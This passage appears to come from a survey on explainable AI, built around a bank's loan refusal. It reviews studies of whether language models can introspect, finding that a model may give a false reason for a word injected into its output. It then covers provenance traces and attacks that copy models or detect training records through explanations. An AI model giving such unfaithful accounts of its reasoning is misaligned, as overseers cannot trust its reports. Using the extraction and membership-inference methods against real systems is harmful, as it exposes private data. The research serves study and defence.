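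The ability was narrow. The models could not predict the length of a long response or the main character of a story they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user who questioned its answer, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*, which would fit these results. A model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would internally compute "Fuji" and then take the "u", but it could not do this for a whole story.

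If that is right, the self-predictions do depend on the same computation that produces the answers. But self-simulation only lets a model predict what it would answer, and the applicant wants to know why. A model could simulate answering 36 + 59, correctly predict that its answer would be odd, and still say that it carries the 1 when it uses a different method.

### When the other model is nearly identical

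*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) points out a weakness in comparing Llama with GPT-4o. Each model may predict itself better than the other can simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. Llama-like answers may be easier for Llama to learn, even if it has no access to its own internal states.

Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore used a stricter measure. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can compare its answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities it computes. They tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Across 21 open models, they found no evidence of privileged access.

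Song, Hu and Mahowald studied models that had not been specially trained to predict their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at this before training, so this finding contradicts Binder and colleagues less directly than it seems to. The objection does weaken the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. It weakens the second experiment less, which compared a model's new behaviour with its own old behaviour.

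Later results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies without being trained for it, although success on one task did not readily carry over to others. Barez and colleagues cite a study of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. In that study, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

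### Injecting a concept

Self-prediction tests what a model knows about its outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) instead tests a model's reports about its internal states by changing those states directly. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

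A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. (Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the work in October 2025, so it does not cover the company's later models.)

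The model's input text was the same with and without the injection, so imitating human reports could not by itself let the model distinguish the trials, and its report had to depend on the activations. But most trials still failed, sometimes oddly. After an injection of "ocean", one response was a denial of any injected thought, followed by a remark that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that the model may invent further details, such as how an injected thought "feels", even when the detection is real.

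Another of his experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains an answer. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he had also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason. This shows that a model's account of an answer can depend on its earlier internal states, and that changing those states can make the account false, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

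### What the detections respond to

Other researchers have reproduced the detections in open models, with widely varying results. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives over a range of prompts. They attribute the ability mostly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Macar, Yang and colleagues raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing the directions in the model associated with refusing requests, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In its own experiments, *Latent Introspection* found that adding a document about introspection to the prompt cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although it had helped a Qwen model.

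Detecting an injection and identifying its content seem to be different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could often detect that something was unusual but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In a single report, the claim to have detected something can therefore depend on an internal state, while the word the model guesses depends on which words are common in text.

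Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even the "yes" may mean less than it seems. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" was true exactly when "something is unusual" was true. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

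They also re-examined a task in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Some labels recorded whether a model was relying on remembered facts or on contradictory statements in the prompt. On one set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", was 50% accurate, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was 57% accurate and the model 48%. Success at this task is therefore poor evidence that a model is reading its own activations.

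Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how deeply a model has to look to detect an injection. They altered the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. They also trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to find the sentence from the model's activations:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
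|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe reached 37.2% even before any training. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and it left a mark that random layers could pass along. Learning to report such an obvious mark does not necessarily give a model access to the subtler states behind its ordinary answers. The base model learned to report it without post-training. This need not conflict with Macar and colleagues' findings, because locating a change is a different task from saying whether there was one.

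### Training a model to report its internals

If self-explanations are unreliable by default, developers could try training models to give accurate ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their internal features, the effects of activation patching, and the effects of removing parts of the input. Each model explained itself more accurately than other models explained it, even when the other models were more capable. Explainers were also more accurate when they were more similar to the model they were explaining. A model is most similar to itself, so some of its advantage may come from that similarity.

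*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain this way. Training a model on explanations also changes its behaviour, but the correct answers in the training set still describe its original behaviour. After training, the explanations matched the changed behaviour more closely than they matched the training answers. If the model had only learned to reproduce those answers, its explanations should have kept describing its original behaviour.

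But a report can be accurate, and even follow changes in behaviour, without depending on the state it describes. Suppose the bank trains its model to report the activity of a neuron that responds to debt. The model could learn to write a high number whenever an application mentions several loans, without using the neuron's value. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass*. They test for it by setting the neuron to a random value and checking whether the report changes to match.

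Ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed the test. The trained models reported natural values accurately, but for late-layer neurons early in the text, their reports matched the values that the researchers set no better than chance. Tang and colleagues then added randomly altered values to the training and used the altered value as the correct answer. Reports of altered values became much more accurate, and reports of natural values improved slightly.

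These experiments suggest that training can either teach the model to write reports that better fit the input or connect its reports to its internal state. There is also evidence that this connection was often missing before training. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model but switched the changes off while it read the text, so that only the reporting stage could differ. Its reports then no longer followed the altered values, which means the original model had not passed the neuron's value on in a form that the report could use.

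Models trained to report on some neurons or layers could not report on others, though they did generalise to new positions in the text. Tang and colleagues mention loan decisions as a possible use for reports about more meaningful features, but a bank would first have to know which features to train the model to report on.

### What result would separate the two accounts

A language model's explanations may come from its training text because the model learns to write what people would write. People explain a sum by describing how to carry digits and a loan refusal by citing the applicant's debts, so the model learns to do the same. Ordinary training doesn't reward an explanation for matching the computation behind the answer. Even a correct explanation may be correct only because the model happens to compute as people do. Reports that look like introspection can often be predicted from the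 input.

The evidence for internal states consists of reports that models could not have derived from text. Concept injection changed what Opus 4.1 reported while its prompt stayed the same. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour moved towards behaviour that no training example had described, and Tang and colleagues' models reported values that had been drawn at random.

Both cases are strong partly because they concern different kinds of report. The successes involve a single concept, a short answer or one neuron, while the clearest failure is an explanation of how a model reached an answer, the kind of explanation the applicant asked for. To find out whether the successes extend to such explanations, researchers would need a decision that the model can reach in two ways.

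Suppose tracing showed that the bank's model can refuse an application through either of two paths, one that responds to the applicant's open loans and one that responds to her postcode. Researchers could leave her application unchanged, suppress the loan path while the model decides, and strengthen the postcode path until a refusal is as likely as before. Then they would ask the model why it refused her. If its explanation still cited her loans, the explanation would not depend on the path that produced the refusal, and its most likely source would be familiar reasons for refusing loans. If it cited her postcode instead, that would be evidence that the explanation depends on the path.

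The switch would need some checks. The altered activations should stay within the range that ordinary applications produce, or the model might be responding to an anomaly. The model should still be able to state how many loans she has, because suppressing the path could have stopped it from mentioning loans at all. A nearly identical model that sees only her application and the refusal should not also name the postcode. If developers had trained the model to report on these paths, the test would have to use other paths to show a general ability.

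For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would not qualify. The applicant does not need an explanation that meets this standard, because the breakdown of her score in the bank's original weighted sum was a correct account of the formula even though nothing in the formula represented itself.

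## Recording the sources of an explanation, and what the record discloses

An applicant who knows how LIME works still doesn't know which version of the model, or which old loan records, produced her explanation. Sokol and Flach therefore want every explanation to come with an explainability trace "if possible", as well as the method's fact sheet. The trace should show which training points influenced the prediction and how the model and its parameters contributed. They cite Koh and Liang's influence functions as a way to find these points, but they don't specify a format for the trace, and their LIME fact sheet doesn't include one.

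### Two traces filled in

A usable trace should let someone else reproduce the explanation and find out what would have changed it. Here is one for the k-means model that put (4,4) in cluster A, and one for a LIME explanation of the loan refusal, with invented details:

| Entry | Centroid explanation of (4,4) | LIME explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | k-means with k = 2, unscaled features | weighted sum, retrained this year |
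| Read from the model | centroids (1.5, 1.5) and (7, 6) | 5,000 scores |
| Data sets and their use | eight points, for training only | this year's loans, for training; loans from five years ago, for LIME's bins |
| Background or sampled data | none | 5,000 artificial applications, four bins per feature |
| Random choices | starting centres (1,1) and (1,2) | seed 17; coefficients also reported for 20 other seeds |
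| Influential training points | (9,8) and (2,2) | not measured |
| Tests | deleted each point in turn | explanation changed when the bank randomised the parameters |

The deletion test showed that deleting (2,2) moves the query to B, as deleting (9,8) does. The earlier discussion of centroids missed (2,2). Without it, A's centroid shifts to (1.33, 1.33), which is 3.77 from the query, while B's is 3.61 away. Deleting any of the other six points leaves the assignment unchanged. The assignment therefore depended on one record in each cluster, and the explanation shows neither record.

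LIME cannot list the data points that influenced its explanation. A past borrower's data can affect the explanation by helping to train the model or by shifting the edge of a bin. LIME measures neither effect, so the bank would need a separate influence method. But the trace does show that the bins are five years older than the model.

Because LIME samples at random, Sokol and Flach suggest fixing the seed. This makes the explanation reproducible, but LIME might have ranked the features differently with another seed. The trace therefore needs to include results from several other seeds as well as the one the bank used.

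### Following training rows back to the raw data

Faults can enter the data before training. In their position paper *From why-provenance to why+provenance*, Missier and Torlone (2024) ask which operations a data set went through, which rows each operation changed, and why it selected those rows or new values. Their earlier software records the operations and changed rows automatically for common Python tools, partly by comparing the table before and after each step.

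The "why" question is still open. For example, some methods shrink a training set by clustering the records and discarding near-duplicates. A log can show that the method discarded a borrower's record, but to explain why, it would also need to include the representation the method used, the clusters it found and the record's position in them. Missier and Torlone think the operators would have to report this information, because software that only monitors them from outside has no access to it.

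Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, connect such records to individual predictions. XEE stands for "eXplainable End-to-End", and they define it as

XEE(x) = {prov(d) for every training point d that influenced the prediction for x}

where prov(d) is the history of d, back to the raw data. They built one example, using the passenger list of the *Titanic*:

1. A script dropped the names, tickets and cabins. It filled in missing ages with the median and missing ports with the most common port, then turned class, sex and port into columns of zeros and ones.
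2. Their provenance tool, PROLIT, recorded what the script did to each row.
3. A small neural network learned to predict who survived.
4. TracIn, which estimates influence from the training run, ranked the training passengers for the prediction about passenger 436, a 14-year-old girl in first class. It returned passengers 234, 775 and 262.
5. PROLIT retrieved the history of passenger 234, a girl in third class. Her age was missing, so the script had filled it in before encoding her sex.

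The paper speculates that the three passengers may resemble passenger 436 in age or sex. Age is a doubtful reason for passenger 234, because the history shows that the script supplied her age. The other two passengers were 54 and 3 years old. A list of influential rows alone would not have shown that passenger 234's age came from the script.

The example shows that the two tools can work together, but not that the resulting explanation is right. Missier and colleagues did not check whether these passengers influenced the prediction. Their diagram gives the filled-in age as 5, an implausible median for a ship's passengers. PROLIT also has a language model rewrite the preparation script before recording what the script does, so a mistake in the rewriting could end up in the record.

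XEE also works only with explanations made of training points. SHAP instead returns scores for features, which have no row history to look up. Support for SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, text and images is still a proposal, as are user studies and versions for large data sets.

Such records can be too detailed for most people to read. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) describe a working prototype of a chatbot that receives provenance records in its prompt and answers questions about them. They tested it with six simulated users and no real ones, and a language model graded the conversations. Average grades out of 5 ranged from 4.2 to 5 for correctness and from 3.4 to 4 for transparency. The chatbot mixes the records with its own background knowledge, so a reader may not be able to tell which an answer came from.

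### Provenance as a requirement that engineers can check

An engineer cannot easily test a requirement such as "the model shall be interpretable". *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* replaces it with requirements to save particular items, and an engineer can check whether each item was saved. For a linear regression, the items were the training and test data, the preparation steps and the fitted function. The researchers then used the record to reproduce the function in Excel.

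They could not reproduce a second model this way. For this model, a classifier explained by counterfactuals, they saved the data, the preparation steps, the selected features and the counterfactuals, and used them to map which inputs led to which predictions. But this list of requirements leaves out the model. Without the model or its outputs, nobody can check whether a saved counterfactual would have changed the prediction. A complete log can also accurately record a wrong explanation, such as the loan breakdown with its signs reversed.

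Both experiments were proofs of concept. The logging tool had no proper place for preparation steps, so the researchers had to store them as model parameters. They propose to build a better tool.

### Describing the training data to users

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) studied what people do with information about training data. Their explanations answered questions about how the data was collected, whom it covered, its recommended uses and its known problems. After interviewing 17 people about an early version, they dropped questions about the data's creators, funding and maintenance because participants found them less useful.

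In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four imaginary systems. The data for predicting reoffending and for recognising facial expressions had obvious problems, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The data for university admissions and for recognising speakers were fairly balanced. These are the median ratings:

| Rating | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|
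| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Machine learning experts and beginners did not differ significantly, though each group had ten people at most. In interviews, all 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust. The content mattered to 22 of them, while the other five trusted the systems more just because somebody had provided an explanation. Demographics were the most influential part for 18 participants.

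The ratings don't show how much of the difference came from the explanations. The same two systems always had the flawed data, and people may trust a bail system less than an admissions system regardless of their data. The study also had no group without explanations. The interviews are better evidence that people used the content of the explanations, since several participants pointed to specific problems in the data.

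These explanations describe a data set without connecting it to a prediction. One expert said that a rejected student from India might suspect the model if only 1% of the data came from Indians. The imbalance would be a good reason to investigate, but the student would need a trace of the decision to learn whether the imbalance had affected it.

### How explanations give away the model

The applicant can work out the bank's coefficients from the breakdown of her score. Her income of 30,000 added 1.5 and her three loans subtracted 2.4, so the coefficients are 0.05 per thousand of income and −0.8 per loan. If the letter also states her score of −0.5, the constant must be 0.4, and she has the entire formula.

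Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show that gradients reveal a model's weights, even when the model is more complicated than a linear one. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so one query is enough. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off, and the change reveals that unit's weights.

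The toy loan network from the section on model internals has a unit that switches on when income passes 20,000. For an applicant with no loans, the gradient is (0, 0) at an income of 15,000 and (0.1, 0) at 30,000. The difference, (0.1, 0), is the unit's contribution to the gradient. An attacker can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between the two incomes. Under some conditions on the weights, the attack needs on the order of h log h queries for a network with h hidden units. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of input features.

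For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. To copy a convolutional network that reads digits with 95% accuracy, they needed 10 queries with gradients or 1,000 with outputs alone. For a similar network on CIFAR-10 photographs, they needed 100 queries with gradients or 10,000 with outputs alone. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks. The attack also worked on the digit network when the queries were random noise. Ten gradients produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 outputs produced one with 71%.

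*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, describes MEGEX, a newer attack that needs no real data from the model's field. Earlier attacks of this kind had to estimate gradients from repeated predictions, but MEGEX takes them directly from the explanations.

### How explanations give away people

*Membership inference* is an attack that tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be sensitive in itself, for instance if a model was trained only on people who had defaulted. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, carried it out using gradients. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training points, so the output is often flatter around them and the gradients are smaller. For an explanation with scores φᵢ and mean φ̄, the attacker guesses "member" when

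Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)² ≤ τ

The attacker can choose the threshold τ by training imitation models on similar data. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Data set | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | no |
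| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | no |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | no |
| US census | 85% | 85% | no |

The attack succeeded only where the model did much better on its training data than on new data, and even then it failed on photographs, whose gradients vary too much from one image to the next. It would also fail on the bank's weighted sum. One letter is enough to recover that model's formula, but its gradient is the same for everybody, so it can't be used to tell who was in the training data.

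Explanations added no information when the attacker already knew the model's loss on a record. They matter more when a system releases only a decision and an explanation, as the bank does in its letter.

Explanations that show influential training records are much more revealing. Shokri and colleagues found that a training record often appeared in the explanation of its own prediction, so an attacker could submit a person's record and see whether it came back. They then tried to recover whole data sets. Random queries kept returning the same few unusual records, such as mislabelled ones, so they designed queries for regions where those records had little influence. This recovered almost all the records in data sets with many features. For data sets with few features, they instead submitted the records they had already recovered as new queries, which exposed a significant part of the data.

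People in minority groups were at particular risk of having their data disclosed, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. In Koh and Liang's hospital example, showing the four children's influential records would have been the quickest way to explain the model's mistake, but it would have disclosed their medical data.

By 2025 the literature on these attacks had grown considerably. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight works each on membership inference, model extraction and *model inversion*, which reconstructs missing information about an input. According to *TIER* (2026), in the best current membership attack, the attacker uses feature scores to decide how to alter a record before sending it back to the model. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites attacks that reconstruct faces from heat maps, infer race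 or gender from explanations, and recover private inputs from Shapley values.

In the bank's model, for example, the applicant's income has an interventional Shapley value of −0.5, calculated as 0.05 × (income − 40) with income in thousands. Someone who sees this value and knows the formula can work out that she earns 30,000, even if the bank has removed her income from the document.

### What the defences cost

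A defence against one attack may do nothing against another. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients at many noisy versions of an input. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing when they used it to infer whether an input was in the training data, but Milli and colleagues found that it gave the model practically no protection from copying. The noisy versions also lie outside the normal data, so SmoothGrad may protect privacy by making the explanation less accurate.

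Sokol and Flach suggest giving blurred thresholds, or only a direction such as "slightly more". For example, the bank could round every contribution to a whole number. The applicant would then read that income added 2 and loans subtracted 2. With the constant of 0.4, this adds up to an approval, although the bank refused her. An attacker could avoid the rounding by inventing an applicant with an income of 300,000 and ten loans. The contributions would be exactly +15 and −8, so the attacker could still work out both coefficients. Rounding would therefore harm the honest applicant more than the attacker, unless the bank also limited who could ask for explanations and how often.

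Differential privacy adds noise so that no single person's record can change a result by much. *DeepLeak* notes that researchers have used it to protect explanations, and *TIER* proposes a different defence, built into training. But noise that hides a person's influence also makes it harder to report that influence accurately, which is the trace's purpose. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a conflict between resisting attacks, predicting well and explaining well. It also warns that leakage makes a model more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

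### Who should see the trace

Many entries that make a trace easier to check also make it more revealing. According to LIME's fact sheet, its coefficients leak no information, apart from what the bins may reveal about the data. That is too optimistic once the trace includes the bins. In the earlier example with data from 0 to 8, the model was f(x) = x and LIME's coefficient was −1.33. The bin means were 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the query fell in the bin with mean 3. The other three means average 4.33, so anyone with these figures can divide −1.33 by 3 − 4.33 and recover the model's own coefficient of 1.

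One answer is to give different readers different versions of the record. Sokol and Flach observe that an explanation system built for certification usually reveals more than a system built for customers. The bank could keep the full trace, show it to an auditor and send the applicant only the part about her own case. The auditor would also need access to the full data, because a company can bias an explanation by choosing which background records to hand over, as Laberge and colleagues showed.

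The applicant would still have to rely on the auditor, who may not recognise every mistake. If her refusal depended on another borrower's loan, which he had repaid but a clerk had recorded as a default, he could spot the error at once. But he has no reason to look at a trace of her refusal, and the bank can't show her his record without revealing his finances to a stranger.
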